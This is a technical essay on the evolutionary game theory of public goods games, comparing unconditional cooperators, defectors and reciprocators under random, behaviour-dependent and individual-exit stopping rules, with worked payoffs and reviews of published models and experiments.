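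It also matters whether random stops hit all agents together or each one separately. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) distinguishes noise in the social environment from perturbations that hit each individual independently. An outage that stopped every session in a population at once would be shared noise. No agent would gain from happening to be in a longer session than another, and ALLD would be ahead on average whenever the outage came.

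The speed of copying can also matter. *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* reports that in some two-player games, selection about as fast as the interactions can change which equilibria are stable. Fast copying probably hurts ALLC. If agents compare themselves only with members of their own session, ALLD's lead is a full token per round instead of 0.5, because successful all-ALLC groups no longer count in ALLC's favour. Wardil and Amaral cite earlier work in which a cooperator's fixation probability fell drastically when only a few individuals collected payoffs before each reproduction.

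### Stopping that depends on behaviour

The sign of the gap can change if defection shortens a session. Thomas and Feldman (1988), in *Behavior-Dependent Contexts for Repeated Plays of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared Tit for Tat, ALLC and ALLD in a two-player game that continues with probability $w$ after cooperation and $u$ after defection. The continuation probability depended on either an actor's own behaviour or the other actor's, and the potential for mutual cooperation was higher in the first case. In some prisoner's dilemmas, a sufficiently extreme ratio of $1-w$ to $1-u$ made Tit for Tat stable and ALLD unstable, so cooperation could become established even among defectors. Wardil and Amaral report that ALLC could also resist ALLD if the continuation probability after an actor's own cooperation was high enough.

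The same idea works in the four-player game with $r = 2$. Suppose an agent has three ALLC partners, and its session continues with probability 0.9 if it contributes and 0.7 if it doesn't. By contributing, it earns 2 a round for an expected ten rounds, or 20 tokens. By defecting, it earns 2.5 a round but expects only 3.3 rounds, for a total of about 8.3. A much smaller difference would be enough. With three ALLC partners, contributing gives the higher total whenever

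$$\frac{1-u}{1-w} > 1 + \frac{1-r/n}{r},$$

which is 1.25 in this game. If $w$ is 0.9, any $u$ below 0.875 will do.

Whether ALLC can also spread from small numbers depends on whose behaviour determines the continuation probability. The next table gives expected totals for one agent of the rare type and a typical agent of the common type. The continuation probability is 0.9 if the condition in the left column holds and 0.7 otherwise. In the top row, each agent leaves separately and a new one replaces it, so the group keeps four members.

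| Condition for $w = 0.9$ | One ALLD among ALLC | One ALLC among ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself contributes | ALLC 20, ALLD 8.3 | ALLC 5, ALLD 3.3 |
| All four members contribute | ALLC 20, ALLD 8.3 | ALLC 1.7, ALLD 3.3 |
| The agent's three partners contribute | ALLC 20, ALLD 25 | ALLC 1.7, ALLD 3.3 |

If an agent's own behaviour decides how long it stays, ALLC has the higher total whether it is common or rare. If one defector shortens the session for the whole group, each type has the higher total once it is common enough. ALLC needs more than half the population for this, because an ALLC agent gets a longer session only if all three of its partners are also ALLC. If ALLC's share of the population is $x$, the chance of that is $x^3$. If only the partners' behaviour decides how long an agent stays, a defector among contributors gets the full ten rounds, and ALLD again has the higher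 total.

### Totals and rates

These comparisons all use an agent's total from a single session. If agents instead start a new session as soon as the last one ends, an ALLD agent loses very little when a session is cut short. Suppose it always finds three new ALLC partners. Over 100 rounds, it plays about 30 sessions and earns 250 tokens, while an ALLC agent plays about ten and earns 200. ALLD therefore earns 2.5 tokens per round and ALLC earns 2, the same as if the stopping rule had applied equally to both types.

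Waiting time between sessions can reverse this. If every agent is idle for $d$ rounds after each session, an ALLC agent earns 20 tokens in $10 + d$ rounds and an ALLD agent earns 8.3 in $3.3 + d$. ALLC earns more per unit of time once $d$ exceeds about 1.4 rounds. The effect of behaviour-dependent stopping therefore depends on how long an agent waits for its next group. Comparing session totals is equivalent to assuming a very long wait.

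This problem arises wherever individuals have different numbers of interactions. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, which studies populations where some individuals have more neighbours than others, finds that accumulating payoffs and averaging them can lead to markedly different evolutionary outcomes. The way a rate is calculated can also affect the outcome. *Interaction times change evolutionary outcomes* (Křivan and Cressman, 2017) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which pairs of cooperators stay together longer than other pairs. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, cooperators and defectors can stably coexist if cooperating pairs last more than nine times as long as other pairs and fitness is the average payoff per unit of time. If fitness is the average total payoff divided by the average duration, three times as long is enough. A population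 of only cooperators is unstable in either case.

Such mixtures are possible because long sessions also affect who plays with whom. In Křivan and Cressman's public goods model, agents from disbanded groups immediately form new groups at random, and fitness is payoff per round. If all-ALLC groups stay together while mixed groups break up, ALLC agents spend more time with each other than they would by chance. In a social dilemma, a population of only ALLC is still never stable, and one of only ALLD always is. But ALLC can persist alongside ALLD if it starts common enough and its groups last long enough.

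For four players with $r = 2$, Křivan and Cressman's equations imply that ALLC can persist only if all-ALLC groups last more than 17 times as long as all other groups. If the other groups average 3.3 rounds, all-ALLC groups must average at least 57, which requires a continuation probability above 0.98. Just above this threshold, about three-quarters of the agents in the stable mixture are ALLC. The requirement falls to five times as long if all-ALLD groups also stay together and only mixed groups break up quickly, because defectors then spend less time with contributors. With continuation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the longer-lasting groups last only three times as long as the others, so ALLD takes over under either rule if agents find new groups at once.

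## When agents leave one at a time and ALLC can gain

ALLD's advantage under a group-wide stop depends on the group keeping its size. Wardil and Amaral show that if members leave one at a time and nobody replaces them, selection can favour ALLC, even though no agent changes its behaviour. Their result depends on what happens to the shared resource as the group shrinks.

### The model

In the model, each session starts with $n$ agents drawn at random from a population of $N$, where every agent is either ALLC or ALLD. Each member stays for the next round with probability $w$, regardless of its type or what the others did, and members who leave don't come back. The session continues only while at least two members remain, and it lasts at most $T_{max}$ rounds, a cap that represents limited time.

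Agents accumulate payoffs over the rounds they play. A Moran process then replaces one agent, with each agent's chance of reproducing proportional to $1 - s + s\pi$, where $\pi$ is its total payoff and $s$ is the strength of selection. All payoffs then return to zero and a new session begins. Only the $n$ agents in a session earn anything between reproductions, and the rest have a payoff of zero. Wardil and Amaral call this the most severe scenario for cooperation. Their results didn't change qualitatively when they let more groups play before each reproduction.

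The multiplication factor $r$ stays the same as members leave, so the MPCR rises. With ten agents and $r = 8$, a contributor gets back 0.8 of its token. With eight members left it gets back 1, and with four it gets back 2. Once fewer than eight remain, a contributor gets back more than it puts in, and the social dilemma is gone. Biologists call contributing under these conditions weak altruism, because the contributor benefits from it but non-contributors in its group benefit even more.

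### Behind in every group, ahead on average

ALLD still earns exactly one token more than ALLC in every round of every mixed group. ALLC can have the higher average all the same. Suppose that sessions have shrunk to two agents, that $r = 8$, and that half of a large population is ALLC. The payoffs for one round are:

| | Partner is ALLC | Partner is ALLD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC earns | 8 | 4 | 6 |
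| ALLD earns | 5 | 1 | 3 |

In a mixed pair, ALLC gets 4 tokens and ALLD gets 5. But ALLC's average also includes pairs of two contributors, who earn 8 each, and ALLD's includes pairs of two defectors, who earn 1 each. On average, ALLC earns 3 tokens more than ALLD, which is $r/2 - 1$, the net return on its own contribution. Both types are equally likely to meet a contributor, so the result doesn't require ALLC agents to find each other.

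This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes how a microbial strain's share can fall in every group but rise overall, if the groups that start with more of it grow much larger. The idea has a long history in biology. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024) notes that the usual replicator-equation treatment of public goods games is nearly identical to the trait-group framework that Wilson proposed in the 1970s, in which individuals interact in temporary groups and then mix again.

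The reversal matters only if agents compare their payoffs with those of the whole population, because ALLD still earns more than ALLC within every session. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025) restricts comparisons to members of the same group, but its game includes players who sit out for a fixed payoff, so it doesn't show that ALLC could survive such comparisons against ALLD alone.

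### The critical size and the best $w$

The average number of members in round $t$ is $n w^{t-1}$. Wardil and Amaral simplify the problem by treating every group as if it had exactly this size. In a round with $m$ members, ALLC's lead in average payoff across the population is then

$$\frac{Nr - m(N+r-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

which is positive when

$$m < \frac{Nr}{N+r-1}.$$

In a large population, this critical size is $r$. It is slightly lower in a small population because an ALLC agent can't be its own partner.

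ALLC's lead doesn't depend on how many ALLC agents there are, so the same type has the advantage whether it is rare or common. Adding up the rounds gives the fixation probability of a single ALLC agent under weak selection:

$$\rho \approx \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \frac{s}{2N}\left(T N r - (N+r-1)\,n\,\frac{1-w^{T}}{1-w}\right)\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, which Wardil and Amaral set at $T_{max}$ or the round in which the mean size falls to one, whichever comes first. The payoff difference they print just before this formula has its sign reversed and a misplaced "$-1$" in an exponent. As printed, it would mean that ALLC gains in large groups and loses in small ones. Rederiving it from their single-round payoffs gives the signs shown here, which agree with their fixation formula and their conclusions.

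ALLC does best at an intermediate $w$. If members leave very quickly, the group soon becomes small but hardly any rounds follow. If they almost never leave, the session reaches the cap while the group is still large. In the approximation, the best value is the one at which the mean size reaches one exactly in the last permitted round:

$$w = n^{-1/(T_{max}-1)}.$$

With $N = 100$, $n = 10$, $T_{max} = 10$ and $r = 8$, the critical size is about 7.5 and the best $w$ is about 0.774. The mean size is 7.7 in round two and 6.0 in round three, so ALLC is behind in the first two rounds and ahead in the other eight. With $s = 0.001$, the formula gives ALLC a fixation probability 1.8 per cent above the neutral value of $1/N$. At $w = 1$, all ten agents stay for all ten rounds, as in a session with a fixed end, and ALLC's fixation probability is about 1.4 per cent below neutral.

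A single ALLC agent takes over with a probability of 1.018 per cent at the setting of $w$ where selection favours ALLC, and 0.987 per cent at the setting where it favours ALLD. In both cases, the agent will almost certainly disappear. The difference between the two settings is so small partly because selection is very weak and only a tenth of the population plays between reproductions.

A later cap helps ALLC. If sessions can last up to 100 rounds, the best $w$ rises to 0.977, and the formula gives a fixation probability 19 per cent above neutral. Wardil and Amaral conclude that cooperators should keep playing when there is no cap. A cap hurts ALLC because it can end the session before the group has become small, not because of backward induction.

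### What the average size leaves out

Treating every group as average in size overstates how well ALLC does. In round ten of the example, the mean size is one, and the formula still includes that round as one in which agents play. But a session is still running in round ten only if at least two of the ten members remain, and the probability of that is 26 per cent.

The exact calculation for a large population is not much harder. Let $p = w^{t-1}$ be the chance that a given member is still there in round $t$. If it is there with $m - 1$ others, contributing changes its payoff by $r/m - 1$. Averaging over all group sizes of at least two gives ALLC's lead in that round, per agent that started the session:

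$$\frac{r}{n}\big(1-(1-p)^n\big) - p - (r-1)\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

At $w = 0.774$ and $r = 8$, this works out as follows:

| Round | Mean members left | Chance that at least two are left | ALLC's lead in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 100% | −0.20 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 100% | 0.03 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 98% | 0.32 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 81% | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 26% | 0.15 |

Over all ten rounds, ALLC leads by 2.1 tokens, compared with 3.9 under the mean-size approximation. In the population of 100, the gain in fixation probability is then about 0.9 per cent instead of 1.8. The gain now peaks at a higher $w$, about 0.81, but is still just below 1 per cent there. ALLC keeps some advantage from roughly $w = 0.16$ to $w = 0.93$.

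In a large population, ALLC gains when $r$ is above the average number of members over all the rounds that agents play. At $w = 0.774$, sessions last about 7.5 rounds, with 5.2 members on average, so $r$ must be above 5.2. The approximation counts all ten rounds, including those in which nobody has a partner left, which lowers the threshold to 4.1. At $r = 5$, it therefore predicts that ALLC gains, although ALLC loses.

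*Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out* (Ginsberg and Fu, 2017) studies a single round in which each invited player has a probability $\alpha$ of being unable to take part. Examples include a hunter who finds the road flooded and a delegate who falls ill before a conference. For a large population, the threshold for $r$ is again the average size of the groups that play. If five players are invited and each has an even chance of turning up, 2.5 turn up on average, but the threshold is 2.9 because groups of fewer than two don't play.

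Ginsberg and Fu prove that the threshold falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises. In a large population it never falls below 2, because almost all the remaining games have two players when $\alpha$ is large, and contributing in a pair benefits the contributor only if $r$ is above 2. They also report that a small population helps contributors, which contradicts the critical size above. The contradiction appears to come from a missing factor of $1/n$ in their payoff for defectors, which turns a small disadvantage for contributors into an advantage.

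Because $r$ must exceed 2, ALLC cannot get ahead in the four-player game with $r = 2$, where contributing at best breaks even. Individual exit still reduces ALLD's lead, which at $w = 0.8$ without a cap is about 1.2 tokens per session, compared with 2.5 if the whole group stops at once. ALLC would need an $r$ of about 2.9 to get ahead.

Slower exits lower the threshold if there is no cap. When $w$ is close to 1, members leave one by one, and a group of $m$ stays at that size for about $1/(m(1-w))$ rounds. It therefore spends longer at each smaller size, and the threshold approaches

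$$\frac{n-1}{\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n},$$

which is 2.8 for four agents and 4.7 for ten.

### Constant $r$ and constant MPCR

This assumes that $r$ stays constant as the group shrinks. If the MPCR stays constant instead, a contributor loses $1 - r/n$ in every round, whether it has nine partners or one, and exits only reduce the number of rounds. With a constant MPCR of 0.8, ten agents and $w = 0.774$, ALLD finishes a session 0.8 tokens ahead. With a constant $r$ of 8, ALLC finishes 2.1 tokens ahead, although the two games are identical in the first round.

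*Dilemma of Dilemmas* (Shank, Kashima and colleagues, 2015) describes the MPCR as a property of the individual's choice and the multiplier as a property of the group, because the multiplier determines what everyone would earn under full cooperation. When people leave a group, some models keep the multiplier constant and others keep the MPCR constant. Wardil and Amaral mention earlier work that rescales the multiplier whenever someone drops out, which preserves the dilemma at every group size.

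In many real cases, $r$ falls as members leave, but less than in proportion to group size. *Group-size dependent synergy in heterogeneous populations* (2022) considers groups in which $r$ grows with the number of members, as it might if people with different skills achieve more together. Suppose $r$ is 8 for ten agents and grows with the square root of group size. Contributing then raises an agent's own payoff once six or fewer members remain, whereas seven would be few enough if $r$ stayed at 8. The faster $r$ falls as members leave, the smaller the group has to become before contributing does this. If $r$ falls almost in proportion to group size, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff even in a pair.

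Experiments with people suggest that when group size changes, players who can adjust their behavior respond differently depending on whether the multiplier or the MPCR stays constant, though the results are mixed. Shank and colleagues had 390 people play in groups of two or five. With a constant multiplier, groups of five cooperated less than pairs. With a constant MPCR, groups of five cooperated more than pairs if the benefit was low and about equally if it was high.

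In *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020) ran a one-round game with 820 people. When $r$ was fixed at 1.6, average contributions out of 20 tokens were 13.6 in groups of four, 11.0 in groups of twenty and 12.7 in groups of forty. The difference between groups of four and forty wasn't significant, although the incentive to contribute was weakest in groups of forty. When the MPCR was fixed, group size had no significant effect. By contrast, *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* reports that groups of forty provided the public good significantly better than groups of four in a game where the benefit of full cooperation grew with group size but the cost of contributing didn't.

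These experiments compare separate groups of different sizes, so none shows what people do when their own group shrinks. Keeping the money remained the more profitable choice in all of them. The results don't apply directly to ALLC and ALLD, which ignore group size, so for these agents only the behavior of the resource matters.

### Shared resources with a constant $r$

A resource has a constant $r$ if each contribution creates a fixed total benefit and the remaining members divide it. Suppose ten AI agents work through a common batch of jobs, and any of them can spend an hour of computing time on an index that saves eight hours over the whole batch. If the agents always split the batch equally, each saves 0.8 hours in a group of ten and 2 hours in a group of four. Here $r$ is constant, and an agent in the group of four gains from building an index because it saves more than the hour it spends.

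The same index can also have a constant MPCR. If each agent has its own separate jobs and the index saves 0.8 hours on each agent's work, the remaining agents gain no more when another leaves. The total benefit falls from 8 hours with ten agents to 3.2 with four. Bug fixes, documentation and shared safety warnings mostly work like this, because one agent's use of them takes nothing away from another's. Individual exit wouldn't help ALLC agents that contribute to them.

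Computing budgets, pooled credits and places in a queue look more promising because agents have to divide them, but a divisible resource doesn't guarantee a constant $r$. In the shared online service described by Willis and colleagues, an assistant that holds back leaves capacity for the others. With fewer assistants, each one's share of that capacity is larger, but congestion is also lower, so freeing capacity is worth less. By the time nobody has to wait, $r$ has fallen to nearly zero.

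Departed agents must also stop receiving their share. If an agent leaves but its user keeps drawing on the common pool, fewer agents contribute but the same number of parties share the proceeds. Even with a constant $r$, contributions have to be very productive. With ten agents and the best $w$ for a ten-round cap, each contributed token must become more than five tokens.

### Who leaves, and who takes their place

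In Wardil and Amaral's model, agents don't choose whether to leave. If they could choose $w$, ALLD would have no reason to leave, because a member that keeps its token always gains something by playing. Contributors, however, might prefer to leave a large group. Ginsberg and Fu studied two-player games in which the chance of missing a game evolved together with the tendency to contribute. Populations mostly drifted towards always defecting or never taking part, although a higher chance of missing games slowed the decline in contributing.

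If a new agent drawn at random replaces each one that leaves, group size and MPCR stay constant, so the effect disappears and ALLD wins again. In *How Group Cohesion Promotes the Emergence of Cooperation in Public Goods Game* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2019), groups also return to full size, but cooperation can still spread because agents choose when to leave. Each agent always contributes or always defects, and it leaves when its group contains more defectors than it tolerates. Contributors with zero tolerance eventually find each other and stay together.

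The outcome depends heavily on how long agents have for this search. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, defectors dominated when agents lived for an average of 20 rounds, and contributors dominated when the average was 1,000. When it was 200, more than half the population contributed if the rest of a group stayed together after one member left, but only about 30 per cent did if one departure broke up the group.

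Exits that depend on behaviour can also work against ALLC, even when contributing raises an agent's own payoff. In the two-player version of the model by Křivan and Cressman, everyone ends up contributing when $r$ is above 2 and all pairs last equally long. If mixed pairs (a contributor and a defector) last five times as long as pairs of the same type, defectors can persist alongside contributors up to $r = 6$, because defectors then spend more of their time with contributors.

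Groups can also become small before play begins. In the voluntary game that Traulsen and Hauert describe, groups shrink as more people sit out, until $r$ exceeds the group size. In Salahshour (2021), *Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation*, nobody sits out, but groups are smaller because ten players split up between two public resources, each with its own constant multiplier. With multipliers of 4.4 and 2.8, contributors and defectors dominate in turn.

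Defectors in Salahshour's model tend to choose the better resource, so contributors can recover in the worse one. Cooperation is highest when the two resources are about equally good. If one is much worse, contributors can't make it profitable enough to be worth escaping to. For unconditional agents, splitting into small groups has an advantage over waiting for members to leave, because the small groups exist from the first round and a cap on the number of rounds doesn't prevent them.

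### An end-game effect in reverse

If $r$ stays constant while the group shrinks, even purely self-interested players have a reason to contribute late in a session. When $r = 8$ and seven or fewer members remain, contributing a token earns more than keeping it, even in a round that everyone knows is the last. Contributions could therefore rise towards the end of such a session.

ALLC gains from those later rounds but loses by contributing in the early ones. At $w = 0.774$, an agent that kept its token while nine or ten members were present and contributed after that would earn about 0.24 tokens more per session than ALLC. ALLC may therefore succeed against ALLD but not against an agent that can count the members of its group.

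People don't always make this switch. Wardil, Silva and da Silva (2019), in *Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, alternated rounds with $r = 2$, where keeping the money earned the most, and rounds with $r = 6$, where contributing everything did. Participants contributed more when $r$ was 6, but many still kept some of their money. When $r$ was 2, they contributed less than people who played with $r = 2$ throughout, apparently because contributing looked like a bad investment compared with the rounds where $r$ was 6.

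## Conditional cooperators and strategies that count rounds

ALLC agents cooperate in every round and ALLD agents defect in every round, so a population of only these two types has no end-game effect. Selection can favour late defection only if some agents react to what the others did and some act on how many rounds remain.

### A reciprocator against ALLD

The simplest type that reacts to others is a reciprocator that follows grim trigger, contributing until another member fails to. Take the usual game with $n = 4$ and $r = 2$, and let sessions continue with probability $w = 5/6$, so that they last six rounds on average. Four reciprocators contribute in every round. If there is an ALLD agent in the group, the reciprocators contribute once and then stop, and everybody earns 1 per round from then on. One agent's expected total depends on its three partners as follows:

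| Reciprocators among the partners | If the agent is a reciprocator | If the agent is ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 7.5 |

The reciprocator is 4.5 tokens ahead if all three partners are reciprocators and 0.5 behind otherwise. If reciprocators make up a share $x$ of a large well-mixed population and the rest are ALLD, the chance of three such partners is $x^3$. The reciprocator's average lead is then

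$$4.5x^3 - 0.5(1 - x^3) = 5x^3 - 0.5,$$

which is positive when $x^3$ is above 0.1, or $x$ above about 0.46. Reciprocators take over if they start above this share, and ALLD takes over if they start below it. The starting mixture now matters, which it never does between ALLC and ALLD.

In general, the reciprocator earns more when

$$x^{n-1} > \frac{1 - r/n}{r-1}\cdot\frac{1-w}{w}.$$

In the four-player game, the threshold share of reciprocators is 0.79 at $w = 0.5$, 0.5 at $w = 0.8$ and 0.17 at $w = 0.99$. It reaches 1 at $w = 1/3$, so if sessions are shorter than that on average, even a population almost entirely of reciprocators can't keep ALLD out. Forward-looking players need the same continuation probability for grim trigger, and Choi and Huhh derive it as the condition for reciprocators to resist ALLD.

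Their model builds on a 1988 paper by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson on reciprocity in sizable groups, which found that cooperators are unlikely to spread from small numbers, especially in large groups. The threshold share shows why. At $w = 5/6$, it rises with group size whether $r$ or the MPCR stays constant:

| Players | Threshold share if $r = 2$ | Threshold share if the MPCR is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
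| 4 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Forward-looking players in a large group with a constant MPCR need only a tiny $w$ to sustain cooperation, but this result assumes that everyone already follows grim trigger. In a mixed population, a reciprocator in a group of 256 benefits from full cooperation only if none of its 255 partners is ALLD.

### How rare reciprocators could spread

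Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, note that very rare reciprocators can't increase if groups form at random. Almost every one of them is alone among defectors, so it pays for one round of contributing and then behaves like everyone else. They calculate how much relatedness would be enough to overcome this, meaning how much more alike than chance the members of a group must be. For very large groups, the answer is approximately

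$$R \approx \frac{-\ln(1-\theta)}{\ln\!\big[(T-1)\,v_\theta/(-v_0)\big] - \ln(1-\theta)},$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\theta$ is the share of members who must contribute for a reciprocator to continue. A contributor gains $v_\theta$ per round when exactly that share contributes, and loses $-v_0$ when it contributes alone. With $r = 5$ and 101 rounds, reciprocators that continue when 40 per cent contribute need a relatedness of about 0.10. Those that insist on 80 per cent need 0.22.

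Tolerant reciprocators therefore spread more easily, but they also let some defectors persist. Suppose reciprocators in the four-player game keep contributing as long as at least two of their three partners contributed. At $w = 5/6$, their average lead over ALLD is $-10x^3 + 7.5x^2 - 0.5$, which is positive only when their share $x$ is between about 0.36 and 0.62. They can therefore start spreading from a smaller share than strict reciprocators need. However, their share then settles at about 62 per cent instead of rising to 100, and contributions continue after the first round in only about half of all groups. Boyd and colleagues compare such mixtures to American public radio, which a small fraction of listeners pay for.

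In *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, players can vary how much they contribute instead of choosing between all and nothing, so reciprocity can also be a matter of degree. Reciprocators then prevail from a much wider range of starting mixtures, and a higher MPCR widens that range further. But they have a realistic chance of invading an ALLD population only when the MPCR is close to its maximum, where contributors get back almost all of what they put in.

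In a finite population, a few reciprocators can pass the threshold share by chance. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations*, use a rule for two-player games with weak selection. Under this rule, a single Tit for Tat agent among ALLD has a fixation probability above $1/N$ if its threshold share is below one third.

For larger groups, the equivalent test is whether the reciprocator's lead is positive on average when each share $x$ has weight $1-x$. In the four-player game at $w = 5/6$, this weighted average is zero, so a single reciprocator in a large population has the same chance of taking over as if payoffs made no difference, even though reciprocators are behind until they make up 46 per cent of the population. Selection favours the single reciprocator if sessions last more than six rounds on average, or more than 120 in groups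 of 16 with $r = 2$.

### Six known rounds

If every session lasts exactly six rounds and everyone knows this, the contest between strict reciprocators and ALLD doesn't change and the threshold is still 0.46, because neither type uses the information. Their payoffs depend only on the average number of rounds, as the formulas in *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012) show for a game of random length.

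However, a known length allows new types. Lindgren and Verendel write $S_k$ for a type that reciprocates up to round $k$ and defects after that. With six rounds, $S_6$ is the strict reciprocator and $S_0$ is ALLD. $S_5$ contributes for five rounds, as long as everyone else does, and keeps its token in the sixth.

Among three $S_6$ partners, an $S_5$ agent earns 12.5 and another $S_6$ agent earns 12. Nobody can respond to a defection in the last round, so the extra half token costs $S_5$ nothing. Once $S_5$ is common, $S_4$ has the same advantage over it, and so on:

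| Type of the three partners | Total for another agent of that type | Total for an agent that stops one round earlier | Total for ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_6$ | 12 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| $S_5$ | 11 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| $S_4$ | 10 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| $S_3$ | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| $S_2$ | 8 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| $S_1$ | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

This is unravelling by selection, in which only the shares of the types change. Each successful step lowers a typical agent's earnings by one token.

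In every row but the last, a lone ALLD agent does worse than the common type. But each step also lowers the share of ALLD agents needed to take over. $S_6$ can resist ALLD if its share is above 0.46, whereas $S_4$ needs 0.55 and $S_2$ needs 0.79. A population with many ALLD agents may therefore go straight to full defection without passing through the last few steps.

This sequence requires reciprocators as well as agents that count rounds, because late defection has an advantage over early defection only if early defection makes others stop contributing. If all three partners are ALLC, an $S_5$ agent still earns 12.5, but an ALLD agent earns 15. Selection then favours defecting in every round, and contributions disappear from the first round as well as the last.

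### Why random stopping doesn't start the chain

Under random stopping with $w = 5/6$, a type that contributes for five rounds and then stops would do badly among reciprocators. It reaches round six in 40 per cent of sessions. In that round it gains 0.5 tokens by keeping its token, but it loses one token in each later round, and on average there are five later rounds. It earns about 10.2 tokens per session on average, while the reciprocators earn 12.

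A type that stops contributing after round $k$ earns $4.5\,w^k$ fewer tokens per session than a reciprocator. This loss is positive for every $k$, so the first step of the chain is never profitable and the later steps can't follow. The argument requires reciprocators to be common already, because random stopping doesn't help them get past the threshold against ALLD.

The loss becomes very small when $k$ is large. A type that stops after round 49 loses about 0.0006 tokens per session, so a few such agents could survive for a long time by chance.

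A cap turns this tiny loss into a tiny gain, as it does for players who look ahead. With at most 20 rounds, the first step of unravelling is worth about 0.016 tokens, compared with 0.5 when the session is known to last six rounds. Each further step under the cap is worth a fifth more than the one before, because sessions are more likely to reach earlier rounds. Unravelling under a distant cap should therefore start very slowly and then speed up. In a small population, chance could easily outweigh the gains from the first steps.

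### Whether unravelling runs to the end

In Robert Axelrod's computer simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative strategies did well. Nachbar attributes this to the restricted set of strategies allowed, which produced a range of purely cooperative equilibria and no equilibrium of pure defection. Nachbar's own simulations kept the equilibrium structure of the finite game, and cooperation died out in them.

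There are also proofs for the replicator equation without mutation. According to Lindgren and Verendel, Nachbar showed that all cooperation dies out in two-round games that start from a mixed population, and Ross Cressman extended the result to games of any known length. Cressman's work on the problem includes *Evolutionary stability in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1996).

Lindgren and Verendel added mutation, which constantly reintroduces every type. In a two-player, ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a population that started entirely as $S_{10}$ unravelled step by step to $S_0$. With a high mutation rate, enough cooperative types reappeared for cooperation to return for a while, and the population cycled. With a low rate, it stayed at $S_0$. They proved that, for these types, a state dominated by $S_0$ is always stable if mutation is rare enough.

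Two more kinds of strategy treat the first round differently. "Convincers" cooperate in the first two rounds even if the partner defects in the first. "Followers" defect in the first round but switch to cooperation if the partner cooperated. Neither kind creates a cooperative equilibrium, so backward induction still leads to defection from the first round.

In a population that always defects, Followers earn the same as ALLD because nobody gives them a reason to switch from defection, so their numbers can slowly grow. Once there are enough Followers, a Convincer that appears by mutation has partners who respond to it, and cooperation spreads until it unravels again. This cycle continued for some payoffs no matter how rare mutation was, and for a wider range of payoffs in longer games.

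Cooperation can still be rare in these populations. Lindgren and Verendel counted cooperation as returning if the average payoff repeatedly rose at least 5 per cent above the payoff from full defection, although it often rose much higher. As mutation becomes rarer, the cooperative part of each cycle shrinks towards zero, because Followers take longer to accumulate. For some payoffs, the population can also settle permanently at defection, depending on where it starts. These cycles are probably harder to get in larger groups, where a single Convincer would need several Followers at once.

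### How ALLC lets ALLD in

Random stopping protects reciprocators from agents that count rounds, but not from ALLC. In a group without defectors, reciprocators and ALLC agents both contribute in every round and earn the same. Selection therefore favors neither, and the share of ALLC changes only by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

Suppose a share $y$ of the population is ALLC, the rest are strict reciprocators, and one ALLD agent appears. In the four-player game with $r = 2$ and $w = 5/6$, it earns 2.5 tokens in the first round. After that any reciprocators in its group stop, but the ALLC members continue, and each of them adds 0.5 to its earnings in every later round. On average its total is

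$$2.5 + 5(1 + 0.5 \cdot 3y) = 7.5 + 7.5y.$$

The other agents earn 12, so ALLD can invade once ALLC makes up more than 60 per cent of the population. Longer sessions barely help, because this threshold never rises above two thirds. When one ALLC agent appears by mutation in a population of 100 reciprocators, ALLC has a one-in-sixty chance of drifting up to 60 per cent, and it will eventually do so if mutations continue.

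When ALLD agents start to spread, reciprocators do better than ALLC agents because reciprocators stop contributing after one round. Whether cooperation survives depends on how many reciprocators remain when ALLD starts to spread.

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, simulated this with a population of 20 agents playing a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. The population spent much of its time as a mixture of Tit for Tat and ALLC, with everybody cooperating. Whenever ALLC's share drifted high enough, ALLD invaded, and cooperation could return only after Tit for Tat invaded ALLD again. Sigmund and Nowak (1995), in *Invasion dynamics of the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, likewise describe Tit for Tat's role in the evolution of cooperation as essential but transient.

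García and Traulsen also describe earlier work in which Tit for Tat's payoff was slightly reduced because the strategy is more complex. This gave ALLC an advantage over it, so ALLC no longer needed luck to spread. The same could happen with software if monitoring other group members lowers an agent's payoff.

Occasional mistakes can have the opposite effect. Choi and Huhh assume that cooperators sometimes fail to contribute by accident. A strict reciprocator stops contributing after such a mistake, while an ALLC agent continues after the others have stopped and earns less. Choi and Huhh prove that a population of strict reciprocators can resist both ALLC and ALLD if mistakes are rare and $w$ is high enough.

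Mistakes also end cooperation early, especially in large groups. If each member of a group of strict reciprocators has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake per round, full cooperation lasts about five rounds in a group of four and fewer than two in a group of 64, compared with six without mistakes. More tolerant reciprocators can also become stable, but only if mistakes are frequent enough that one extra defector would often make the group stop cooperating, and not so frequent that cooperation collapses without one.

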